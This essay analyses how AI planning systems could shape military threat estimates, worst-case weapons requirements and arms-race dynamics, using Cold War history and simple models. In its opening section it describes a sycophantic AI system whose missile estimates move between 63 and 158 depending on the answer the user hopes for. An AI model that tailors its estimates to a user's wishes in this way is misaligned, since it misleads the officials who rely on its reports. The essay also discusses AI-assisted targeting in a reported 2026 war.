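| The user asks the system to | Short flight multiplies odds by | Pause multiplies odds by | Chance the missile is ready | Expected missiles in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the program | 1 | 1 | 56% | 120 |
| Show that the rival is deploying | 4/3 | 2 | 77% | 158 |
| Show that the program is in trouble | 1/2 | 1/2 | 24% | 63 |

A reviewer who read only one of these reports would find nothing wrong with it. American analysts disagreed in the same way about the pause in Soviet testing in 1958 and 1959.

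Suppose that satellite photographs show the likely launch sites are empty, which is 20 times as likely if the missile is in trouble as if it is not. The three estimates fall to 31, 46 and 23. The gap between the highest and the lowest shrinks from about 95 missiles to 23, although the system is as sycophantic as before. Good evidence reduces the effect of the user's wishes on the estimate, so AI that helped collect and check evidence could reduce the bias even if nobody fixed the model. The danger is greatest on questions such as a rival's future plans, where decisive evidence may not exist.

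A ministry could also run all three framings on purpose. Allen and Peterson recommend comparing neutral, confirming and disconfirming versions of a question, because an answer that changes between them depends on something other than the evidence. This would have been expensive with human staffs, but with AI it costs almost nothing. It would tell the minister that the record supports anything from 63 to 158 missiles. (How many weapons to buy against such a range is a matter of hedging rules.)

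### Old threat assessments in the training text

AI models are trained on text that includes past threat assessments. Cold War officials were selective about what they publicized, so the public record may be more alarming than the secret files would justify. But a model's training data would also include later histories explaining how claims of a bomber gap and a missile gap proved false. It is unknown which influence is stronger, and the answer could differ between a model trained mostly on English and one trained mostly on Chinese.

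Spiro offers some indirect evidence that models pick up human forecasting errors. He compared the average errors of his three models with those of people on Metaculus in five subject areas. For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. He infers that the models inherited the bias from human writing. But five data points are weak evidence, and the similarity disappeared in questions resolved later.

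If inherited alarm proved to be a problem, developers could train a planning model on how past estimates compared with what rivals built. That record is short and mostly concerns one rival, so a model could learn that threats are usually exaggerated and then miss a real one.

### One model for every agency

Some agencies that disagreed with the CIA were right, as Army and Navy intelligence were in the missile gap debate. The dissents in the footnotes of National Intelligence Estimates were useful because separate staffs had read the evidence for themselves.

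If every agency used one model with the same instructions, the footnotes might vanish. A president could then take five matching figures as five confirmations, when they all came from one calculation. If each agency wrote its own instructions, the footnotes would probably survive, but they would reflect the agencies' wishes and give the president no second reading of the evidence. In the missile-test example, the air force's system might report 158 missiles and the treasury's 63 only because each agency had asked for something different.

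Averaging repeated answers from the same model would remove random variation but leave the model's bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, a task similar to estimating the size of a missile force. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, the researchers found that the remaining errors were unrelated from one copy to another, so averaging many copies would cancel them out.

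### Setting several models against each other

The obvious reply is to use models from different companies and let them check one another. How well this works depends on whether they make different mistakes. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the variance of the error to

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

of what it was for a single forecast. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At that level, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 8 percent, and averaging any number of similar ones could never reduce it by more than about 12 percent. He cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people reduce the typical error by 32 percent.

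The contrast may be overstated, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even excellent independent forecasters would have correlated errors on Spiro's questions. But other tests also find that different models make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. So as models improve, checking one company's model against another's may help less.

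A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, but this may not mean that voting wasted knowledge. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right about as often.

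The forecasting tournaments offer more encouraging results for small teams. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus found that the two best bots together beat the best one alone, that teams of up to ten did about equally well, and that larger teams did worse. Wilson reports that in the summer round, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. A ministry would therefore need to choose a few models by their records, but it would have few records of long-range military forecasts to go by.

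Averaging estimates is also a mistake because it hides disagreement. A president reading the 1960 estimates could see that the evidence was weak, because the Air Force expected far more Soviet missiles than the Army did. A ministry could preserve this kind of warning by printing each model's estimate separately, with the assumptions behind it. Readers would then know to be careful when the models differed, though they still couldn't be confident when the models agreed, because the models might share a mistake.

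Human analysts could supply some of the missing independence if they wrote their own estimates before seeing the models' estimates. They could be useful even if they were no better at forecasting than the models, as long as they made different errors. But many forecasters already use AI for research, and analysts who started from a model's summary of the evidence could repeat its mistakes even without seeing its forecast.

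## How worst-case planning turns estimates into requirements

After making an estimate, a ministry must still decide how many weapons to buy. In the missile-test example, the same evidence supported anything from 63 to 158 missiles, and the ministry would have to choose a number to plan for. Worst-case planning means choosing a number near the top of that range, to match the most dangerous plausible rival instead of the most likely one. Even a planner with an unbiased estimate and no budget to protect might do this and ask for far more weapons than the state turns out to need.

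### Planning for more than the likely threat

A newspaper seller faces a simpler version of the problem when ordering copies before knowing how many people will want one. Ordering too many wastes the cost of the unsold copies, and ordering too few loses sales. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution also applies to weapons.

Let *c*ᵤ be the cost of being one unit short and *c*ₒ the cost of having one too many. Another unit is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, times *c*ᵤ, is greater than the chance of not needing it, times *c*ₒ. The planner should therefore stop at the quantity that has this probability of being enough:

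*c*ᵤ / (*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ).

Suppose that being one short is nine times as bad as having one too many. The planner should then use the 90th percentile of the estimate, the number that the rival has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

Suppose also that the rival is equally likely to have more or fewer than 200 missiles, and that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. Such an estimate can't fall below zero and has a long upper tail, which suits forecasts that may be wrong by a factor of two or three. A parameter called sigma measures its width. If sigma is 0.8, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true number is between 90 and 445. The planning figure is

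200 × exp(1.28 × 0.8) ≈ 560,

where exp means a power of *e* (about 2.718) and 1.28 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile.

Nine times out of ten, 560 will turn out to be too many. Historians might then suspect threat inflation, even though nobody misstated anything. Whether 560 is overbuilding depends on the goal the government declared. A declared goal of 90 percent confidence requires 560, but if the government said only that it wanted to match the rival, its officials added 360 without announcing it.

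AI could reduce the margin by improving the estimate. With a sigma of 0.3, the true number probably lies between 150 and 270, and the planning figure falls to about 290. But the planner will still ask for more than 200 as long as uncertainty remains and a shortage is worse than an excess. A more cautious minister could also undo much of the gain. If the minister considered a shortage 99 times as bad as an excess, the figure would rise from 290 to about 400 with the same intelligence.

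AI systems may not follow this rule reliably. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, on ordering stock for 15 rounds. When each unit sold for 12 and cost 3, and demand could be anything from 1 to 300, the best order was 225, but the models' average orders ranged from 148 to 182. When each unit cost 9, the best order was 75, but the averages ranged from 158 to 175. The models stayed too close to average demand, about 150, as people also do. They kept making this mistake even when given the formula, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost exactly right when demand was lognormal and shortages were costly.

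A defense planner with this bias would ask for less than the worst-case rule recommends, which would work against overbuilding. A current model could avoid the bias by calculating the answer with software. The models also reacted more strongly than people did to demand in the latest round, and a planner that did the same might raise its requirement after every alarming report.

### Margins on top of margins

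A real requirement depends on several uncertain quantities, such as how many missiles the rival has, how many warheads each carries and how many of the defender's weapons will fail. A cautious staff may add a margin to each estimate.

Suppose a requirement is the product of three independent factors, each lognormal with a sigma of 0.4. The 90th percentile of each factor is about 1.67 times its median. A staff that uses the 90th percentile for all three gets a requirement 1.67³, or about 4.7, times the median requirement.

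But three unlikely pieces of bad news seldom arrive together. When independent factors multiply, the squares of their sigmas add up, so the sigma for the whole requirement is √3 × 0.4, or about 0.69. Its 90th percentile is

exp(1.28 × 0.69) ≈ 2.4

times the median. Almost half of the stacked requirement is therefore excess, even for a government that wants 90 percent confidence. The stacked figure provides nearly 99 percent confidence, which would be right if a shortage cost about 75 times as much as an excess. Nobody chose that ratio.

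Margins can also accumulate as estimates pass between offices. If cautious analysts report 560 missiles when their middle estimate is 200, and planners mistake 560 for the middle of the range, the same rule gives about 1,550. Cold War analysts often leaned toward the threatening case. Garthoff writes that nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That was for policymakers to decide, but analysts sometimes decided it themselves by hedging.

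The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined the nuclear forces of all the American services in one attack, shows evidence of stacked margins. The staff that wrote it in 1960 came mostly from the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. SAC's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records a complaint by the Pacific Command's representative that the plan's methods gave the enemy every advantage while downgrading American capabilities. He and his Atlantic counterpart called the plan's requirements "far in excess" of what the task needed.

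Other cautious assumptions added to the total. The planners counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation. They also counted no damage from weapons that missed their targets, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that the misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reproduces many of these objections. Burke and the two commands had been fighting SAC for control of nuclear planning, so they had a motive to find fault. But George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, commanded no forces and also suspected that the methods created unjustified requirements.

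An AI planner could remove stacked margins by simulating the factors together. It would draw thousands of random combinations and find the number of weapons that was enough in 90 percent of them. Ordinary software can do this, but AI would make it easy to do for every requirement and could also search the supporting documents for margins that earlier offices had already added.

The simulation would have to allow for factors that move together. A rival that builds more missiles than expected may also build better ones. If each pair of factors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the right multiple would be about 3.5 instead of 2.4. If the factors always moved together, the staff's 4.7 would be correct. A planner that wrongly treated the factors as independent would leave the country with too few weapons.

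Officials would also have to accept the result. In August 1961 the Navy sent the SIOP staff its own simulation of the plan. General Thomas Power, who headed both the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the planning staff, thought its assumptions were unrealistic. According to the SAC history, he also complained that civilian organizations had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped his staff's own hand-played war games and had the information destroyed. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from games of current plans.

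SAC had won the planning job partly because it claimed to have powerful computers. Burr describes a Navy investigation that found the computers did less than 5 percent of the targeting work. SAC had entered some important assumptions as fixed values, including an average explosive yield of 3.8 megatons. An AI planner given cautious assumptions as fixed values would arrive at the same margins as the staff, but faster.

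### How many weapons per target

Planners of an attack also choose how certain they want to be of destroying each target. The chance of doing the specified damage is the damage expectancy, *D*. As with the interceptors, if each weapon independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The number needed is therefore

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.7, a damage expectancy of 90 percent takes about two weapons per target. Raising it to 97 percent takes about three, which increases the force by half.

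Robert McNamara heard about this effect soon after he became Secretary of Defense. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told him that lowering the required chance of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. York's figures agree with the formula for any value of *p*. If a certain number of weapons reduces the chance of failure to one in ten, doubling the number reduces it to one in a hundred.

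SIOP-62, the first SIOP, aimed for a very high chance of damaging its targets, though the declassified figures differ. Burr infers from a partly censored directive that the planners wanted a 90 percent chance of severely damaging nuclear targets. Unredacted (2011), a blog on declassified documents, cites a Joint Chiefs report that gives 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States. Burke complained that the figure was 97 percent for 202 aim points. A preemptive attack with the whole force would have delivered more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets, about three per target.

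The planners also exceeded their instructions. The Joint Chiefs had asked for at least a 75 percent chance of delivering the necessary weapons to each target, but *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) reports that the plan averaged 85 percent. By the same formula, going from 75 to 85 percent takes over a third more weapons. A minimum with no maximum gives a cautious planner no reason to stop at the minimum. An AI planner told to meet the minimum at the lowest cost would stop once it got there.

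When planners send several weapons to make sure that one arrives, more than one usually does. McNamara noticed this and worried about "fantastic" levels of fallout. He asked how many weapons the staff would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and the answer was three of 80 kilotons each, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki.

The Defense Atomic Support Agency defended the plan in a study, which concluded that the forces on alert were "meeting but not excessively meeting" the damage their guidance required. But Burr notes that the study looked at the effect of single weapons, while the plan often sent several to one target. Because the study compared the forces with their guidance, it also could not show whether the guidance itself was sensible.

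Admiral Roy Johnson, the planning staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, later said in an interview that Burr quotes that SAC's people were never satisfied to kill a target once, because overkill built up their prestige and justified more forces and a larger budget. He may have been right about their motives, but a planner indifferent to budgets would also assign three weapons to a target if the instructions required a 97 percent chance of destroying it and each weapon had a 70 percent chance of success. Kistiakowsky criticized the plan but thought it followed its directives faithfully.

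### Longer target lists

The total requirement is roughly the number of targets multiplied by the number of weapons per target. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) used this approach, starting with the targets and then applying damage criteria and reserves to arrive at the stockpile the command wanted. Motherboard's *The US Declassifies Its 1959 List of Cold War Nuke Targets* reports that the study listed 1,100 airfields and 1,200 population centers. If each needed two weapons of its own, the total would be 4,600.

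Target lists grew partly because intelligence improved. According to Burr, the historian David Rosenberg found that intelligence estimates encouraged the Air Force to demand weapons for a growing list of targets. An October 1960 draft of the SIOP assigned the alert force 1,459 weapons and 654 targets. Burr gives the same force 1,706 weapons and 725 targets in SIOP-62, which suggests that the list was still growing. The draft could not include Soviet missile bases because the Americans did not know where the bases were.

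The satellite photographs that ended the missile gap soon also showed American planners where the Soviet missile bases were. By SIOP-64, two versions later, missile sites were among the top-priority targets, according to the National Security Archive (2018). The damage expectancy for this group was 95 percent, and reaching that level takes 30 percent more weapons per target than reaching 90 percent. The Soviet ICBM force then grew until the mid-1970s, and each new launcher could become another aim point.

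The availability of more weapons may have caused some of the growth in the target list. The Army's chief of staff, George Decker, criticized SIOP-62 as a "capabilities plan" that used whatever weapons were available. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a 2012 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, that describes the relationship between targeting and weapons requirements as indirect. A longer target list therefore strengthens the case for more weapons but doesn't automatically lead to an order for them.

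### What AI does to the list and to each weapon

The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 provides the best evidence on AI and target lists. Before the first strikes, the Maven system, using Anthropic's Claude, proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. After three weeks they were striking 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS count cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that Maven delivers targeting information in under a minute, down from 12 hours.

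These figures show that AI made it faster to choose and strike targets. None of them separates the targets AI found from those analysts already knew about, so they can't show how many targets AI added to the list.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites reports that by July, after more than 13,000 strikes, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether striking more of them leads to victory. A planner with the same goal in peacetime could keep finding bridges, depots and radar sites, and each would justify more weapons.

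People may also be unable to check a list that grows this fast. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its findings. A mistaken entry in a peacetime requirement could remain for years because no one would act on it.

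In *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Nimra Javed argues that longer target lists will push states to keep more missiles and drones. She notes that the U.S. Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk missile production after the war, but concedes that there is no evidence AI caused the demand. A simpler explanation is that the Navy had used up much of its stock.

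AI could also reduce the number of weapons needed per target. Better intelligence and guidance would raise the chance that each one succeeds. An invented example shows how this could combine with a longer list, rounding up to whole weapons:

| Case | Targets | Chance each weapon succeeds | Damage expectancy | Weapons per target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1,000 | 70% | 90% | 2 | 2,000 |
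| Stricter goal | 1,000 | 70% | 97% | 3 | 3,000 |
| Stricter goal, better weapons | 1,000 | 85% | 97% | 2 | 2,000 |
| Stricter goal, better weapons, longer list | 2,000 | 85% | 97% | 2 | 4,000 |

An attacker can save even more weapons when there is time to see whether the first one worked. Maven already analyzes the results of strikes. With a 70 percent chance of success per weapon, an attacker who fires again only after a miss, up to three times in total, uses an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 weapons per target. The chance of destroying the target is still 97 percent. For 1,000 targets, the attacker would need about 1,400 weapons and a small reserve, instead of 3,000. This could work against depots and factories in a long conventional war. It would be much harder in a nuclear war, in which Burke expected "a lot of confusion after initial strikes".

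### Who chooses how safe to be

Officials must choose the costs *c*ᵤ and *c*ₒ and the damage expectancy *D*, because intelligence about an adversary cannot determine them. In the American system, the Secretary of Defense set the objectives and types of nuclear targets, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs set the damage criteria, according to GAO's 1991 report *Strategic Weapons*. A military officer therefore chose a number that could halve or double the force. Civilian auditors had trouble seeing such choices. For its 2012 review, GAO received briefings on the key guidance documents and the war plan, but not the documents themselves.

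Officials seldom state the two costs. They are more likely to tell a planner to "be safe" or to provide "high confidence". If an AI planner takes high confidence to mean 99 percent instead of 90, it doubles the number of weapons per target. Even an obedient planner has to choose a percentage, because the instruction doesn't specify one.

A loyal system has good reasons not to substitute its own number. Accountable officials should decide how much risk their country runs, and they may have information the system lacks. A system that habitually reduced safety margins could also leave the country exposed, and a rival that learned of the habit could exploit it.

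But a planner can tell officials what their margin costs without overruling them. York did this for McNamara, who could still have kept the 90 percent goal. An AI planner could do the same without being disloyal, by attaching a short table to every requirement that gives the number of weapons at several levels of confidence and the ratio of costs that would justify each.

The table might not reach the person who should decide. Power saw the criticisms from Kistiakowsky and the other services, and still thought the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. An AI planner working for him would have reported to someone who did not want to change the guidance. Kistiakowsky could study the plan only because Eisenhower signed a letter giving him nearly as much authority as the Secretary of Defense. A president's AI planner would need similar access to the services' assumptions.

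### When the possible loss is the whole country

Worst-case planning is easiest to defend when a shortage could lead to national destruction. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1959 that winning a general war was so vital that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side". On this view, a 9-to-1 ratio of costs is far too low, and a planner should not worry about wasting money.

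Under the rule, the margin should grow with the stakes. But when a shortage is far worse than an excess, the planning figure depends on the most extreme part of the estimate, where there is hardly any evidence. If a shortage were a million times as bad as an excess, the planning figure in the first example would be about 9,000 missiles with a sigma of 0.8 and about 830 with a sigma of 0.3. No intelligence agency could reliably estimate the size of build-up that the Soviets had only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding.

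The rule also counts every missing weapon as equally harmful, which is often false. If 400 delivered warheads are enough to deter an attack, having 399 does not mean national destruction, and another hundred beyond the 400 add little safety. A missing weapon therefore matters much more among the first few hundred than after that.

Excess weapons can also be catastrophic. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned in January 1961 that fallout from SIOP-62 could make American weapons "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". A larger arsenal may also create more chances for an accident or a mistaken launch. If the harm from having too many weapons includes these dangers as well as the purchase price, the ratio may be much lower than Twining's argument suggests.

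Worst-case planning still makes sense for some purchases. Protecting a command post or keeping a submarine hard to find costs relatively little and gives a rival less reason for alarm, so a country can afford to do more than it is likely to need.

More importantly for weapons that threaten a rival, the formula assumes that the size of an order doesn't affect demand. That is true for a newspaper seller, but a state's order for missiles may change how many its rival builds. Garthoff finds that American estimators almost never allowed for this and treated Soviet plans as given. A planner that prepares for 560 missiles when the rival would otherwise have built 200 could give the rival a reason to build more.

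## Action and reaction between rival planners

In a September 1967 speech, Robert McNamara explained the arms race mainly by the way one state's preparations lead its rival to build more. He said security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" about what an enemy could do and intended to do. But Soviet planners could reason the same way, and each side could see the other's preparations.

Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes McNamara's claim that actions, "or even realistically potential actions", by either side necessarily trigger reactions by the other. Potential actions matter because a missile takes years to build. Planners who wait until the rival has deployed a weapon may respond too late, so they plan for what the rival might have by the time their own weapon is ready. If both sides do this, each builds against a larger force than the other intended, and both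 can end up with more than they need.

McNamara had not always worried about this. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to take the requirement for strategic forces "and double it and buy it", because the country could not risk having too few.

Garthoff thinks American estimators treated Soviet plans as given partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. An analyst who believes a rival is arming for conquest has little reason to ask whether it would arm less if the analyst's own country did.

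### Missile defense and multiple warheads

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defense around Moscow, which American officials expected to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. It was also building the Tallinn air defense system across its northwestern approaches, and some American analysts mistook that system for a missile defense.

The United States planned its response before it knew how far the Soviet defenses would spread. McNamara wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that American planners had to assume some sort of missile defense around the major Soviet cities by the early 1970s. He wanted to speed up Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and to deploy the Minuteman III with three independently targetable warheads. More warheads would overwhelm the defense, and decoys would confuse it. In his calculations, he assumed that the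 Soviet system would work as well as the American Nike-X, although he believed it was far inferior.

The large Soviet defense never appeared. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), a memorandum to an American committee on missile defense, reports a colonel's finding that the United States had already built or programmed enough weapons to overwhelm a much greater defense than the intelligence agencies then expected. The Soviets later deployed multiple-warhead missiles of their own, which alarmed Washington in turn.

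This sequence fits McNamara's account but doesn't prove that each step caused the next. McNamara had already recommended a Minuteman designed for multiple warheads in 1965, when there was less evidence of a Soviet defense. Soviet engineers might also have developed multiple warheads whatever the Americans did, because one missile could then replace several.

McNamara was also trying to prevent a second round, in which an American defense would lead to more Soviet missiles. The Joint Chiefs wanted to deploy Nike-X to protect 25 cities. McNamara's staff estimated how many Americans would die in 1976 if the Soviets struck first, with and without a Soviet response to the defense:

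| American defense | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if they add missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

In the last column, the Soviets add 200 mobile missiles against the smaller defense and 650 against the larger one. The 200 missiles eliminate almost all the benefit of the smaller defense.

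According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), McNamara told President Johnson and the Joint Chiefs that it was "inconceivable" that Moscow would not respond to an American missile defense. He predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither better off. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He also thought that a response would divert Soviet resources and that uncertainty about the American defense would strengthen deterrence whatever Moscow did.

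General John McConnell of the Air Force said the Soviet defense had not been wholly wasted, because it had forced the United States to spend heavily on penetrating it. McNamara answered, "we have over-reacted". Both could be right, because a weapon that doesn't work can still be worth building if it makes the rival spend more than it cost to build. Later in the meeting, McConnell recommended missile work partly for that reason. An AI planner told to weaken a rival's economy might propose weapons mainly to provoke a reaction, and its own government would still be left with the weapons.

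McNamara's prediction also depended on how much damage Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. He estimated that if 22 million American deaths were enough, they could offset the defense for a quarter of what it cost the United States. If they needed to threaten 66 million, offsetting it would cost them two-thirds more than the defense. He was sure they would pay, but he had no Soviet document showing how many deaths they considered enough.

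In June 1967 McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defenses were destabilizing. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Three months later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript of the San Francisco speech, McNamara warned that a heavy American defense would strongly motivate the Soviets to cancel it out, and then announced a light one against China. Rostow (1967) noted in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the light system could also protect the Minuteman force from Soviet attack to a significant degree. Moscow therefore had some reason to doubt that the system was meant only for defense against China.

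The United States never deployed the defense of 25 or 50 cities, so nobody can check whether the Soviets would have built hundreds more missiles in response.

### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at the research institute RAND, attacked the action-reaction account in essays published in 1974. He returned to it in "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" (1976), reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). He argued that if exaggerated fears of Soviet forces drove the American build-up, American forecasts of those forces should have been too high, but they were too low for most of the 1960s.

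Wohlstetter also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had been falling since the early 1960s, whereas in a spiral both sides' spending should rise. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the American build-up of strategic forces leveled off in 1965, partly because of the cost of the Vietnam War, and the massive Soviet expansion dates from the same time. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, observed that the Soviets built up whether the United States was building up or slowing down.

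Arms Control Wonk also quotes Wohlstetter's complaint that the action-reaction idea was a "portentous tautology". If building up and failing to build both count as reactions, no evidence could refute the theory.

Low forecasts of Soviet missiles did not always lead to modest American plans. McNamara wrote in 1966 that Soviet ICBM deployment had passed the previous year's intelligence forecast but not the "higher than expected" case on which the American program was based. The United States could also underestimate Soviet missiles while overestimating Soviet missile defenses, and McNamara cited the expected defenses as a reason for more warheads.

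Falling spending is harder to explain away, but spending is a poor measure of the threat to a rival. McNamara projected that by 1976 the United States would have 6,931 warheads on 1,683 missiles, about four per missile. The number of missiles had stopped growing, and replacing the warheads on an existing missile is cheaper than building a new silo or submarine. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen an American build-up even as the budget fell.

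Soviet officials later described their build-up as a response to American plans. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they recalled seeking superiority in ICBMs because they believed Washington meant to keep its lead. Even with more ICBMs they felt insecure, because they thought American intentions were aggressive. This would explain why they kept building after the Americans slowed down. But former officials have a motive to present their choices as defensive. The interviews also include reasons that had little to do with any American action, such as the lower cost of heavy land-based missiles and a geography that made submarines hard to deploy.

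Wohlstetter's argument refutes the claim that every build-up "necessarily" triggers another. The historian Michael Howard credited him with demolishing the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a response to an American threat, and Podvig supports Wohlstetter on this point with his finding that industrial inertia drove the Soviet build-up of the 1970s. Wohlstetter's argument is much less successful against the weaker claim that each side's build-up made the other's larger than it would otherwise have been.

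### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pacifist who pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, wrote down a simple model of this weaker claim between the two world wars. Let *x* be one state's weapons and *y* its rival's. In the symmetric version, where both states behave alike, their arsenals change each year by

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *ax* − *my* + *g*.

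The coefficient *a* is the strength of reaction, measured as the number of weapons a state adds each year for each weapon its rival has. Restraint, *m*, represents the cost and fatigue that grow with a state's own arsenal. The constant *g*, Richardson's "grievance", covers everything that makes a state build regardless of its rival's arsenal, such as old hostility, ambition or pressure from its own industry.

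The arsenals stop changing when both rates are zero. Because the states are alike, *x* and *y* are then equal, so (*m* − *a*)*x* = *g* and each side has

*x* = *g* / (*m* − *a*).

With *g* at 20 weapons a year and *m* at 0.5, two states that ignored each other would stop at 40 weapons each. They would stop at 100 each if *a* were 0.3, and at 200 if it were 0.4. At 0.5 or above there is no equilibrium, and the arsenals grow until something outside the model stops them. A small increase in reaction therefore adds many more weapons when reaction is already almost as strong as restraint.

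A change in one state's planners can affect both states' arsenals. Suppose that one state adopts AI planners that raise its *a* from 0.3 to 0.4, while its rival's planners stay at 0.3. The first state's arsenal rises from 100 to about 138, and the rival's rises from 100 to about 123.

The model also shows why the dispute with Wohlstetter was hard to settle. A state with *a* = 0 and *g* = 50 also stops at 100, so the size of an arsenal isn't enough to tell whether reaction or domestic pressure produced it. The theory also allows one side to build while the other stands still. If one side holds at 100 and the other has only 20, a state with *a* = 0.3 and *g* = 20 will at first add weapons at a rate of 40 a year and will keep building until it catches up. The Soviets overtook the Americans in ICBMs, which the model can explain only by a larger grievance or a reaction to something other than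 launchers.

States don't follow the equations mechanically. Leaders may decide, for example, that 400 delivered warheads are enough and stop reacting. The coefficients can change with a new government, and nobody can measure them directly. Because the numbers here are invented, they can illustrate how the parts of a claim about AI fit together but can't be used to forecast an arsenal.

### What speed does and doesn't change

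A common worry is that AI will intensify an arms race by making planners faster. In Richardson's model speed alone does not enlarge the arsenals:

| Case | *a* | *m* | *g* | Weapons on each side | Years to get halfway from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Everything twice as fast | 0.6 | 1.0 | 40 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Stronger reaction | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 200 | 6.9 |
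| Weaker restraint | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20 | 200 | 6.9 |
| Only reaction twice as fast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | No limit | – |

If every coefficient doubles, the states reach the same 100 weapons in half the time. The level rises only if reaction or grievance grows relative to restraint, so the last row is the worrying case. AI might help a ministry answer a rival's program within days, while the budget offices and legislatures that could refuse the funding still work on a yearly cycle.

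Even if a faster build-up stopped at the same level, diplomats would have less time to notice it and propose a limit, and a government would have bought most of its weapons before it learned whether its fears were justified.

Speed can also help, because slow decisions can destabilize the balance between rivals. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a fuller version of Richardson's equations. Once the delay passes a critical length, the equilibrium becomes unstable, and the arsenals can rise and fall repeatedly.

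The simple symmetric version shows why. Suppose that each side's decisions take effect some years after the figures on which it based them. A state that is behind keeps adding weapons after it has caught up, its rival then does the same, and the lead swings back and forth. The swings grow when the delay is longer than

π / (2(*a* + *m*)),

which is about two years in the starting case. Doubling every coefficient cuts the limit to one year, so planners who react more vigorously but still wait as long for their weapons could make the competition less stable. An AI planner could avoid much of this by counting what both sides already have on order, which a careful human staff can also do.

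For missiles, most of the delay is in development and production. If Johnson had approved Nike-X in January 1967, the first part would have been ready in fiscal year 1971 and the 25-city system in 1974. An AI system that reduced a year of planning to a week would have brought those dates forward by less than a year. It could also have designed components faster, but workers would still have had to build the radars, pour the concrete and test the interceptors.

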